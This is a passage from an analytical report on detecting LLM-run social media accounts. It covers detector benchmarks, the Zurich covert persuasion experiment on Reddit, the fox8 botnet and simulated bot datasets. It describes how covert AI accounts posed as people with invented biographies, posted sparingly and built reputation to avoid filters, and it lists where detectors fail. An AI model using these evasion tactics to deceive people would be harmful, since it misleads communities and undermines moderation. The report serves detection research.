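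Katyal's age feature has a similar weakness. It counts every account's age up to the same day, 1 January 2018, which is equivalent to recording the account's creation date. A bot opened on that day and still posting in December 2026 would be about 3,260 days old, well above the average age of the human accounts in Katyal's data. Retraining would fix the cut-off, but it would need current accounts with reliable labels.

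Verified status alone classified 82% of the *TwiBot-20* accounts correctly, five points short of the best model. Hays and colleagues attribute this to how the researchers built the dataset. They started from well-known users and worked outwards through connected accounts, which brought in many verified people, and they automatically labelled every verified account human. Disagreement among annotators could exclude an unverified person but never a verified one. Nearly half of the humans in Katyal's dataset were verified, so a similar process may have made classification easier there, although Hays and colleagues didn't examine that dataset.

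### Training on some collections and testing on others

A simple rule that finds a real difference between bots and people should also work on accounts that someone else collected. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on one collection at a time and tested them on each of the others, using four account-history signals (followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships). They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Most of the forests did about as well as guessing, and a few did much worse, which can happen if the bots in one collection are very active and those in another are nearly silent.

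They then trained on all the collections except one and tested on the one left out.

| Collection left out | Balanced accuracy on accounts from the training collections | Balanced accuracy on the one left out |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts reached from well-known users, 2020 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Accounts that Botometer users reported as misclassified, 2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Accounts that retweeted Italian tweets, 2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
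| Accounts using US midterm election hashtags, 2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Accounts tweeting about stocks, 2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Spammers, fake followers and the "earthquake" humans, 2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Sample from Twitter's live stream, 2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Purchased fake followers and checked humans, 2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Accounts that tweeted malicious links, 2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Spammers caught by decoy accounts, 2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

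Six of the ten results lie between 0.52 and 0.57. Three are good, but the 2015 and 2017 collections contain the same purchased fake followers, so leaving one out did not really hide its bots from the classifier. Hays and colleagues attribute the third good result to similar collection methods.

Hays and colleagues also tested the premise behind Botometer's separate classifiers for each kind of bot. They used small decision trees to predict which collection an account of a given type came from. The predictions were 97% accurate for spammers, which came from seven collections. Human accounts also differed between collections, with a balanced accuracy of 0.43 across six collections, compared with 0.17 by chance.

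Katyal expects that adding data about who follows whom would help, since a language model can't rewrite that either. This may be right, but detectors built on such data also struggle with unfamiliar accounts. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) split one dataset into ten communities and found that ordinary follow-graph detectors worked poorly outside the community they were trained on. Methods that first learned general patterns without labels did better.

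The most direct check on Katyal's recommendation is *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026). Qiao, Tang and colleagues trained detectors on 13 older collections and tested them on two newer ones, *TwiBot-20* and a 2023 set that includes LLM-run accounts. In a paper published about three months later, Katyal says no public dataset of confirmed LLM-driven bots with manual labels existed.

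The measure, macro-F1, averages two scores, one for bots and one for humans, each of which combines precision and recall. Guessing by coin toss would score about 40% to 50%, depending on the mix of bots and humans.

| Detector | What it used | Accounts from 2020 | Set with LLM-run accounts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Profile data | 60% | 23% |
| AdaBoost, another method that combines simple rules | Profile data | 68% | 27% |
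| RoBERTa, a language model | Posts | 49% | 80% |
| Qiao and colleagues' own method | Profile data | 77% | 87% |
| Qiao and colleagues' own method | Profile data and summaries of posts | 77% | 94% |

The classifier is a random forest, like Katyal's, and uses broadly similar information. It misclassified most of the 2023 accounts, so what it had learned from older bots was misleading. The detector that read posts did much better on these accounts, whereas Katyal ranked history above text. Researchers found these LLM-run accounts through slips in the accounts' posts, so their text may be easier to recognise than that of accounts that never slipped.

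The fourth row supports Katyal's position. Qiao and colleagues' method turns the profile into a written description, gives it to a small language model and penalises the model for relying on clues that reveal which collection an account came from. A companion step groups bots from different collections together. With profile data alone, the method scored 87% on the 2023 accounts, while a version without the penalty and the grouping step averaged 35% and varied widely between runs. Profile data contained usable evidence about these LLM-run accounts, but the usual way of training on old bots failed to find it.

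## The University of Zurich's covert accounts on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich used LLM-run accounts to argue with members of the subreddit r/changemyview, without telling the members, the moderators or Reddit. The accounts posed as ordinary people until the team disclosed them. Neither Katyal nor the testers of Botometer had such accounts to study. The Zurich team was studying how persuasive language models are, not how to detect them, so it left out much of what one would want to know about the accounts' histories.

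### How the accounts operated

r/changemyview is a debate forum with nearly four million members. A member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The rules ban bots and undisclosed AI text.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous draft paper, describes the researchers' replies to 1,061 posts. Software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to one of three kinds of reply. Some replies used only the post itself. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The models wrote 16 candidate replies for each post, and another model chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed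 the comments before the accounts posted them. Many replies included an invented personal history.

These accounts were semi-automated because humans reviewed the comments. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of an article from the news site 404 Media, the researchers argued that this review kept them technically within the rule against bots. They said they were checking for harm. The draft doesn't include the number of comments they rejected, so it is hard to tell how unsupervised software would have done.

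The accounts also posted very little. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments over about four months, or roughly 15 a day. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) gives the researchers' own average as 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be the total for all 13 accounts, since ten posts a day from each would have produced more than 15,000 comments. Each account therefore posted about once a day, in a forum that receives some 7,000 posts daily. A rule against unusually frequent posting would have missed them, and they had no product to advertise.

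### The 21 accounts that Reddit removed

The team started with 34 accounts. Ho reports that the researchers told forum members Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the accounts within the first two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but nobody else sees its posts. According to Administrata, the researchers attributed the bans to Reddit's automated spam filters. The subreddit's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) said in *META* that Reddit's staff had removed the accounts for violating the terms of service, but the moderators were relying on a list from the researchers.

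A Reddit spokesperson says in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, quote Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, as saying that Reddit was "able to detect many of these fake accounts". Lee also said that Reddit had not known about the experiment. These statements can both be true if Reddit's filters caught the accounts as ordinary spam and nobody realised that one team ran them all. Neither Lee nor the spokesperson explained what had triggered the removals.

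Without knowing what triggered Reddit's filters, we can't tell whether account age or karma helped catch the accounts. The researchers created the accounts, so they may well have been new and without karma when they first commented. In that case the filters could have caught them for the same reasons that Twitter caught its early spammers. But Reddit can also see details that visitors can't, such as an account's internet connection, and 34 accounts run by one team could easily have had such details in common. The draft gives neither the accounts' creation dates nor their karma at the first comment, and the moderators' list gives only usernames.

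The filter removed 21 of 34 accounts, a recall of 62%, which is impressive given that the comments were fluent and a person had approved them. With so few accounts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 76%. This interval is probably too narrow because it treats the accounts as independent, and a filter that recognised a feature several accounts shared would have caught them together.

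Nobody has published the filters' false positive rate. The table shows why that rate matters for a hypothetical 10,000 new accounts, 500 of them LLM-run, assuming the filters catch 62% of the LLM-run accounts.

| Humans removed by mistake | LLM-run accounts removed | Human accounts removed | Precision | LLM-run share of the accounts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 309 | 95 | 76% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 309 | 475 | 39% | 2.1% |
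| 10% | 309 | 950 | 25% | 2.2% |

Removal could be strong or fairly weak evidence that an account was a bot, depending on the false positive rate. Passing the filters lowers the chance that an account is LLM-run from 5% to about 2%, and the last column shows that this hardly changes with the false positive rate. This is useful to Reddit as a whole but of little help to a moderator, because every account whose comments a moderator ordinarily sees has already passed the filters. The moderator still has to find the remaining 2% by other means.

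### The 13 that stayed

If the researchers' timeline is right, Reddit removed 21 accounts in two weeks and none of the other 13 during the rest of the experiment. All 13 were still active on 26 April 2025, when the moderators told the forum about them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) says the researchers had told the moderators on 17 March. With no removals among 13 accounts, each could still have had up to about a one-in-five chance of being caught during the rest of the experiment, but the contrast with the first two weeks is large.

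The 13 accounts may have survived because the filters check new accounts most closely and treat accounts less strictly once they have some age and karma. The 13 may also have differed from the start in some way that the filters did not detect, or the researchers may have changed how they ran the accounts after the first bans. Alpert and Adams add that Reddit may have known about the 13 and chosen not to act, and they call the accounts' survival an unanswered question.

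The 13 accounts that were not shadow-banned built good reputations. In their draft, the researchers report more than 10,000 comment karma across all the accounts. They later told forum members that the comments had earned over 20,000 upvotes and 137 deltas. Other users could not see comments from shadow-banned accounts, so nearly all of this must have gone to the 13. Split equally, 10,000 karma would be about 770 each. By contrast, most of the suspected Russian accounts on Reddit's 2018 list had no karma.

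The delta counts also seem to cover only the 13 surviving accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed note that publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. That range can't cover all 34 accounts, because they would then have more than 200 deltas between them, not 137. It does fit the 13 surviving accounts, which would average between ten and eleven if they earned all 137. On this forum, a delta is itself a mark of reputation and is harder to earn than an upvote.

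The accounts may have earned these reputations with good arguments, or at least with arguments that readers liked. According to the draft, 18% of personalised replies earned a delta, as did 17% of replies based only on the post and 9% of replies from the model trained on past winning comments, compared with 3% of comments by humans. The researchers had excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because the posters or moderators later deleted them, which may have affected these rates. Alpert and Adams also object that the study had no controls for trolls or other bots, so bots may have awarded some of the deltas. Dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives a cruder rate of about 8%, still well above the human rate.

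The Zurich accounts show that an LLM-run account can earn a reputation through what it writes, a possibility that Katyal's simulation left out. A moderator who took rising karma and several deltas as signs of a real person would have been reassured by all 13 accounts.

Karma could still be useful evidence despite this case. Calculating a likelihood ratio would require the karma of each bot account and of human accounts of the same age, but the researchers published neither. The comparison might even show that high karma was more common among these bots than among new human users, in which case low karma would be slight evidence that an account is human.

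### Whether anybody noticed

The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", and took this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. Nothing published since contradicts the claim, and the moderators told 404 Media that they had not known about the experiment while it was running. But a lack of public complaints is weak evidence that nobody was suspicious.

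The forum's rules probably discouraged public complaints about suspected AI accounts. When the CMV Mod Team disclosed the experiment, it assured members that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts under that post, which implies that calling another user's comment AI-generated would normally risk breaking the rule. Someone who suspected an account might have reported it privately, downvoted it or moved on, and none of these would appear in the replies to its comments.

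The researchers made the claim in a draft they wrote while the experiment was still running, and they don't describe a systematic search of the replies. Other members couldn't read comments from the 21 shadow-banned accounts, so a lack of suspicion about those accounts means nothing. Jaidka and Ahmed, who analysed the comments in 2026, did not examine the replies or test whether readers had doubts. The claim is therefore untested, and testing it would require the forum's private reports from those four months as well as the public threads.

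### What the comment record contained

After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments for others to study. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 comments by 33 accounts. If the 33 include all 13 accounts that Reddit did not remove, at least 20 of the removed accounts had commented before removal, so the filters did not block them at sign-up. The archive has about 250 fewer comments than the Zurich researchers' total, and neither source explains the gap.

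The analysis used a language model, Llama 3.3, to label each comment. It labeled 43% of comments as making first-person claims to an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic experience. Three-quarters of comments cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies of human arguments on the same forum, in which most comments made no claim to authority and those that did relied mostly on experience. They call the difference the "discursive signature" of the covert accounts.

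That is promising for detection, but the comparison is rough. The human figures come from other studies, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that comparing bots with humans in the same threads remains a priority. The analysis found disagreement or correction in 93% of the bots' comments, far more than among humans, but the forum's rules may explain part of that difference. Direct replies to a post on r/changemyview must challenge some part of it, and the bots wrote almost nothing but direct replies, whereas earlier human samples may have included comments from further down the discussion. The labels also describe groups, and nobody has tested how many individual accounts they would identify or how many articulate humans who often cite studies they would wrongly flag.

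Two patterns concern the accounts' comment histories as a whole, which are closer to what a moderator sees on a profile page. The 1,532 comments in the archive are spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts hardly ever returned to a discussion. Even if every comment missing from the archive was a follow-up, at most 15% of the total came from a return to a thread. A person who had tried to persuade somebody would often answer the reply. The median comment was 226 words long, and the middle half fell between 200 and 256 words, a narrow range for casual writing. Both patterns could distinguish these accounts from regular members, but Jaidka and Ahmed report no equivalent figures for humans, and many people on Reddit post one long comment and leave.

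Contradictions in an account's invented biography may be another clue. The analysis counted 657 comments with a first-person identity claim, about 20 per account on average. The pipeline wrote each reply for a specific post, and the researchers don't mention comparing new comments with the account's earlier ones, so an account could easily have contradicted itself about its age, job or nationality. Jaidka and Ahmed processed each comment separately, so they did not look for contradictions, but their dataset is public and someone else could. Contradictions would not prove automation, since people lie about themselves online too.

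If any of these patterns holds up in a comparison with human comments, the comment history remains useful even when its length and the account's karma are not. Finding the patterns would take time, though. No single comment would show that an account never replies to anyone, and a moderator who only checked whether the profile looked active would have been satisfied.

### How far the case generalises

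This evidence comes from one team's work on one forum, which suited the accounts. Members of r/changemyview expect long, structured arguments from strangers, which language models write well, and reward them with a visible token. On a subreddit for a small town or a particular video game, the accounts would have needed local knowledge and repeated contact with the same people, and might have done worse. However, they used 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and operators now have much better ones.

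A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had also refined its automated tools after the incident. The 62% therefore describes how the tools of two years ago performed against the models of that time, and there is no later test of the same kind.

### The aftermath and the chance of a repeat

The outcry over the experiment will make it difficult to repeat. In 2024 the university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did neither. The moderators also complained that the team had switched from the planned values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that one prompt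 the researchers published falsely stated that the people the model was profiling had given informed consent.

The researchers defended the secrecy as necessary, then apologised, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The principal investigator received a formal warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, and that the researchers are responsible for it. The university also plans stricter reviews that involve the affected communities before an experiment begins. Reddit banned all the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the team.

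Researchers can study persuasion without deceiving a forum. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, and the moderators say they have helped more than a dozen research teams that asked first. Researchers can't use a downloaded copy to test whether Reddit's filters would catch an account or whether members would upvote its comments, so a detection study needs live accounts, and it is acceptable only if the platform agrees.

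Reddit presumably still has the creation date and karma history of all 34 accounts, along with the reason its systems removed 21 of them. Publishing this data, with the same data for human accounts opened in the same months, would show whether age and karma played a part in the removals, without a new experiment.

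## Two datasets of LLM-run accounts

The Zurich team knew which accounts it ran but published little about their histories. Two public datasets offer more detail. One comes from a Twitter network that an unknown operator ran until some of its accounts revealed that they were LLM-run. A research team generated the other in a simulated copy of Reddit. Some detectors now score above 97% on both, but the scores depend on how the researchers obtained the accounts as well as on what LLM-run accounts are like.

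### Accounts that posted their own error messages

In early 2023, ChatGPT often used the words "as an AI language model" when it refused a request. An account that posts ChatGPT's output to Twitter without review will sometimes post a refusal by mistake. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the phrase in tweets posted between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

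Most of these accounts probably belonged to people. When Yang and Menczer checked 100 of them by hand, they judged 76 to be humans sharing or retweeting ChatGPT's answers and the other 24 to be likely bots. Some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites. These sites posed as news outlets, took their articles from real ones and urged visitors to install suspicious software. In all, 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts had linked to at least one of the sites. Yang and Menczer concluded that one operator ran all 1,140 accounts and named the network fox8 after one of the sites.

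For comparison, they added 1,140 human accounts, 285 from each of four older collections, and released everything in August 2023 as the *Fox8-23 AI-powered social bot dataset*. It looks much like the labelled benchmark of LLM-run accounts that Katyal thought did not exist.

### Old accounts with little in them

Most fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, although the operator also used some opened in 2023. On average, the fox8 accounts had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had posted 150 tweets. Yang and Menczer don't compare these figures with those of humans, but Katyal's dataset allows a rough comparison. Most fox8 accounts were older than the average human account in that dataset, so they would look human by age alone. Their follower counts would make them look less human, since even Katyal's bots typically had more followers.

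Age and activity together are more revealing. A seven-year-old account with 150 tweets has posted about once every 17 days, whereas Katyal's humans averaged almost five posts a day. The operator registered the three websites in February 2023, so the accounts can't have promoted them for more than about ten weeks before the search ended, and their age shows very little about how long the operator had been running them. Yang and Menczer don't explain how the operator got the accounts. Old, nearly unused accounts are also common among humans, as the dormant party followers flagged by Botometer showed.

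About 26% of the accounts' tweets were original, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. Many accounts also occasionally posted selfies stolen from other sites. Only about 3% of tweets linked to the three websites, so a person who read 20 random tweets from an account would see none of these links more than half the time.

The accounts were easier to identify as a group, by patterns that a moderator looking at one profile would not see. Each account followed about 13 others in the network, and the numbers varied much less than they do among ordinary users. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had posted the phrase. The mix of tweet types was also more uniform than among the humans. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program decided what each account did and how often.

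### Botometer and text detectors on the fox8 accounts

Yang and Menczer also ran Botometer on the fox8 accounts. The version they used scored accounts from 0 to 5, and at a threshold of 2.5 its recall was close to zero, both for the overall score and for the scores for particular kinds of bot. They attribute the failure to its training, which predated ChatGPT.

Yang and Menczer then tried two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. OpenAI's classifier required at least 1,000 characters, far more than a normal tweet, so they joined each account's tweets together. Most of the combined texts scored near zero, which indicates human writing. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also gave every account a probability close to zero. When they ran OpenAI's classifier on single tweets, the accidental refusals scored very high, but the other tweets scored anywhere from 0 to 100.

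Averaging the single-tweet scores for each account worked better. The fox8 accounts averaged 57.7 and the humans 48.6, and a threshold of 52.7 gave the best F1 score, 0.84 (F1 combines precision and recall). But the human scores were far more spread out, with a standard deviation of 9.7 against 2.6 for the bots. If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped, the threshold would catch about 97% of the bots and wrongly flag about 34% of the humans, which matches the F1 of 0.84. The likelihood ratio would be only about 3, so if 5% of accounts were bots, about one in eight flagged accounts would be a bot.

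The field test was consistent with that estimate. Yang and Menczer applied the threshold to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets in May 2023, and it flagged 815 (41%). They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave scores above 60 to "thank you" and "amen". A text detector, like a history rule, can therefore flag people because they have written little.

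### Detectors of AI-written text since 2023

Newer detectors do much better on some texts and no better on others. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human texts and 200 written by recent models, and both detectors classified all 400 correctly. But only some of the texts were Reddit posts, and the rest included research abstracts, encyclopaedia pages and news articles. The human texts also came from a well-known public benchmark that the detectors' makers may have used. Even without those doubts, a detector that makes no errors on 200 human texts could still have a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

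Results were very different for the short disaster posts in *CrisisFake* (2026). A detector made for social media flagged 39.0% of the AI-written posts and 37.8% of the human ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that a post was AI-written. Two language models used as judges did no better. Llama flagged 13.3% of the AI posts and 19.2% of the human ones, and Gemma flagged 1.6% of each.

Detectors also do worse when their makers have never seen the model behind the text. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors found the posts when their makers had information about the model and access to it, but did much worse when an operator had adapted the model and kept it private, and people did worse too.

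In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates, Menczer and colleagues had models impersonate real users and trained a detector on the resulting pairs of human and AI messages. The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.989 on fox8-23, which it hadn't been trained on. This is good evidence that LLM-run accounts can be detected from their text, because the detector couldn't simply have memorised fox8's usual topics. Its advantage over single-post tests may come partly from having many tweets by each account. If so, a long comment history helps the detector, even though the length itself is no sign of a human. The ROC-AUC doesn't show how many humans the detector would flag, though, and the bots' text dates from early 2023.

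### Only careless operators

Every fox8 account is in the dataset because its operator failed to filter out a refusal from the language model. Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 such tweets, under 1% of the roughly 150,000 fox8 tweets in the dataset. Anyone who read the drafts before posting would have discarded the refusals, as the Zurich researchers presumably did. The search would also have missed accounts whose model worded its refusals differently or refused less often.

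The operator's requests also affected the odds of a slip. About 81% of the slips were refusals to write harmful or abusive content, and 12% came from requests the model couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter. Yang and Menczer warn that the high share of hostile requests may be a selection effect, since ordinary requests seldom produce a refusal. An account that chats about cooking for a year would therefore rarely reveal itself this way.

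The search probably also missed part of the same network. Only about 14 of an average account's 74 followers were among the 1,140. Nobody has reported how many of the other 60 belonged to the same operator, but if all of them did, the network would have been around five times as large. About a quarter of the 100 accounts checked by hand looked like bots, which suggests the dataset leaves out roughly a thousand more among the 9,112 that weren't part of fox8. The sample is too small for a precise estimate.

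Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" and expect later operators to be more careful. An operator who doesn't check the output may pay as little attention to timing, profiles and who follows whom. If so, the patterns in the fox8 accounts would be stronger than those in accounts that nobody has caught.

### BotSim-24, a simulated Reddit

Simulation avoids the selection effect, because researchers know which accounts are bots without having to catch them. For *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected posts and comments from six news subreddits from June 2023 to June 2024. They kept 1,907 accounts that annotators judged to be human, then added 1,000 invented accounts run by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics.

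The simulation ran in a closed copy of the six subreddits. A program moved each bot along its own timeline and showed it the posts that would have been visible on each date. The model chose what to reply to and wrote the reply. A bot could thus accumulate a year of comments in less than a year, and no real person read them.

The researchers measured how many posts and comments real users made, how often they made them and how many of the six subreddits they used, and the model planned each bot's activity to match. It also invented the usernames and profile descriptions. The researchers could not simulate account creation dates or karma realistically, so BotSim-24 contains neither and can't be used to test two of the three signals that Reddit moderators rely on. The researchers use "metadata" to mean ten numbers, including the length of the username, counts of posts and comments, the number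 of subreddits and ratios between these.

### How older detectors did on BotSim-24

Qiao, Li and colleagues trained and tested 11 detectors on BotSim-24 and on five Twitter datasets. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five of the detectors on four of the datasets.

| Detector | What it used | Twitter, 2015 | Twitter, 2017 | *TwiBot-20* | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Profile and activity numbers | 97.0 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 75.7 |
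| AdaBoost | Profile and activity numbers | 95.9 | 91.2 | 85.7 | 77.5 |
| Recurrent neural network | Text | 96.2 | 89.3 | 71.3 | 50.8 |
| RoBERTa with a neural network | Text and numbers | 95.1 | 96.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 |
| BotRGCN | Text, numbers and links between accounts | 98.5 | not tested | 86.8 | 89.9 |

Calling every account human would be right 65.6% of the time on BotSim-24. The history-based detectors beat that by 10 to 12 percentage points, while the text-only detector fell well short. Combining text with the numbers gave worse results than the numbers alone. Among language models asked to judge accounts from their text, the best was GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 71% after seeing five examples. Human annotators also found the task difficult.

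The simulator's designers largely determined both results, so the results don't establish that account history is still a better sign than text. They gave the bots activity counts similar to the humans', and the remaining difference reflects how close the match was. With other settings the random forest might have scored 60% or 90%. They also deleted links and formatting from the human comments because the model's comments had none, which removed clues a moderator would normally have. The drop from the Twitter datasets is also hard to interpret, because those include creation dates and follower counts and BotSim-24 doesn't.

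BotRGCN, which uses the links between accounts, scored high for a simpler reason. The real users wrote their comments before the bots existed, so in BotSim-24 bots reply to humans but no human replies to a bot. Qiao, Li and colleagues recognised this and reversed some links to imitate human replies. Accuracy first fell and then rose again as they reversed more. In three real Twitter datasets, between 0% and 14.7% of links ran from humans to bots. On r/changemyview, people awarded the Zurich accounts deltas for their arguments, so a detector that relied on humans ignoring bots would have given misleading results.

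### TRACE-Bot and its profile data

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for LLM-run accounts and tests it on both datasets. One part uses GPT-2, a small, older language model, to process profile text such as the name and description. Another part processes numbers: account details such as follower counts, the scores of two AI-text detectors on the account's posts, and a measure of how repetitive its activity is. To measure repetitiveness, the researchers write each account's posts as a string of letters, with a different letter for original posts, reposts and replies, and check how much ordinary file compression shrinks it. A final classifier combines the outputs of both parts.

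TRACE-Bot was 98.5% accurate on fox8-23 and 97.5% on BotSim-24. Wang and colleagues then removed one or two kinds of data at a time, which shows what data the accuracy depended on.

| Data used | fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Activity pattern only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text detector scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Everything except the profile | 92.8% | 78.3% |

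Profile data alone did as well as the full system on fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24. These data include the name, description, location, and language and time-zone settings as well as account history, so the results do not clearly support Katyal's case for account history. Most fox8 descriptions mention cryptocurrency or blockchains. Wang and colleagues discuss one account in detail. Its display name refers to Bitcoin, its description is a string of cryptocurrency hashtags, and the text part of the system alone classified it as a bot with certainty. A detector that had only learned to recognise cryptocurrency promoters would do very well on fox8-23 but would also flag many human enthusiasts.

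The human accounts in fox8-23 come from collections made years before ChatGPT, while some of the bot accounts date from 2023, so any account in the dataset with a recent creation date must be a bot. TRACE-Bot uses the creation date. Any change in what Twitter recorded about its users between the two periods would also separate the groups, even if it had nothing to do with automation.

BotSim-24 has no creation dates, and the best detector restricted to its ten numerical features reached 77.5%. TRACE-Bot's 99.0% from profile data therefore probably depends heavily on the text of the profiles. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the bots' names and descriptions, while people wrote those of the human accounts, so the detector may have learned to recognize profiles invented by that one model.

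Wang and colleagues split each dataset at random into accounts for training, tuning and testing. They didn't train on one dataset and test on the other, or test on accounts from anywhere else. Random splitting puts accounts from the same operator or simulator in both the training and test sets, so the detector is tested on accounts much like those it was trained on. When Qiao, Tang and colleagues tested ordinary detectors on accounts from collections not used in training, several failed badly.

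The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that the fox8-23 test set had 228 bots and 228 humans, and that TRACE-Bot missed three bots and wrongly flagged four humans, a false positive rate of 1.8% (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 4.4%). If these rates carried over to a population with 5% bots, about 75% of flagged accounts would be bots. The BotSim-24 figures are less certain because Wang and colleagues list 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots, roughly the reverse of the original dataset. If they swapped the labels as well as the totals, their recall for bots is the share of humans that the detector recognised.

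### Accounts that nobody has caught

Newer projects mostly follow BotSim's approach. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) puts LLM-run accounts in a closed environment and feeds them live content from Bluesky, partly to avoid the ethical problems of releasing such accounts on a real network. *TeleTwin* (2026) simulates crisis discussions on the messaging service Telegram as a testbed for detecting influence campaigns that use language models. The labels in these simulations are certain, and researchers can update the simulations when new models appear, which they can't do with fox8. But the accounts' histories still depend on what the designers chose to simulate.

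A detector's 98.5% accuracy on fox8-23 is therefore weak evidence of its recall on accounts that no slip has exposed. Suppose that one LLM-run account in ten resembles those in fox8 and that TRACE-Bot catches 99% of these. Its recall over all LLM-run accounts could then be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%, depending on how many of the other nine it catches. At 5% prevalence and the same false positive rate, only 23% of flagged accounts would be bots at the low end of that range, compared with 75% at 99% recall. The test results can't show where in the range the detector falls, because the test includes only accounts like those in fox8.

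The Zurich archive offers a modest check on detectors because the team that ran its accounts disclosed the experiment, so nobody had to detect them first. The archive lacks creation dates and karma, so it can only test detectors that use text or posting patterns. If a detector trained on fox8-23 or BotSim-24 could also distinguish the Zurich accounts from other members of r/changemyview, it would have passed a harder test than any that Wang and colleagues ran.

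## Old accounts that are bought, farmed or taken over

Account age and karma reflect the time and effort put into an account, so they are evidence of a human user only if bot operators are unwilling to put in that much. An operator can wait for an account to age, earn votes with comments that people like, buy an account that already has a history, or take over someone else's.

Of these costs, language models most reduce the cost of collecting votes. They can't make an account age faster, but an idle account costs almost nothing to keep anyway. Reddit users call it karma farming when an account posts only to collect votes. The bot hunters (users who track suspicious accounts) whose advice Floam collected recognise it by recycled posts and short, agreeable comments. A model can write original, relevant comments instead, and the Zurich accounts showed that readers will upvote them. Bought accounts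 may also get cheaper if sellers use models to build up karma, but there seems to be no long-run record of Reddit account prices to confirm this. A stolen account already has a history, but a model could continue it in a similar style and make the theft harder to notice.

### Retweet accounts from the black market

Operators were using old accounts well before language models could write for them. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2021) studied Twitter accounts that vendors had used to fill orders for retweets. Golbeck had earlier posted 18 deliberately dull tweets from an account with no followers and bought 100 retweets for each, so any account that retweeted them was almost certainly working for a vendor. In 2020, 862 of these accounts still existed. Elmas and colleagues added 5,332 accounts that had promoted the same customers' tweets and that Twitter had since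 suspended.

Both groups were exceptions to the common belief that bots are new and very active. Most of the suspended accounts dated from 2013 and became active in April 2015. Most of the 862 survivors dated from 2009 to 2013 and started retweeting in bulk in March 2017, when they were three to eight years old. The survivors had posted about 6,200 times on average, compared with 24,600 for a control group of human accounts. More of the humans (42%) than the bots (16%) had posted at least 50 times in a single day, which some researchers had treated as a sign of automation. The humans came from older labelled collections, some built around elections and share trading, so they may have posted more than ordinary users.

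The two groups probably had different origins. About 70% of the suspended accounts were created within the same four days in October 2013, which suggests that one operator registered them in bulk. A moderator looking at one of these accounts in 2015 would have seen a profile about 18 months old, with nothing odd about its creation date. Twitter could have seen that thousands of accounts had nearly the same creation date, so account age may be more useful to a platform than to a moderator.

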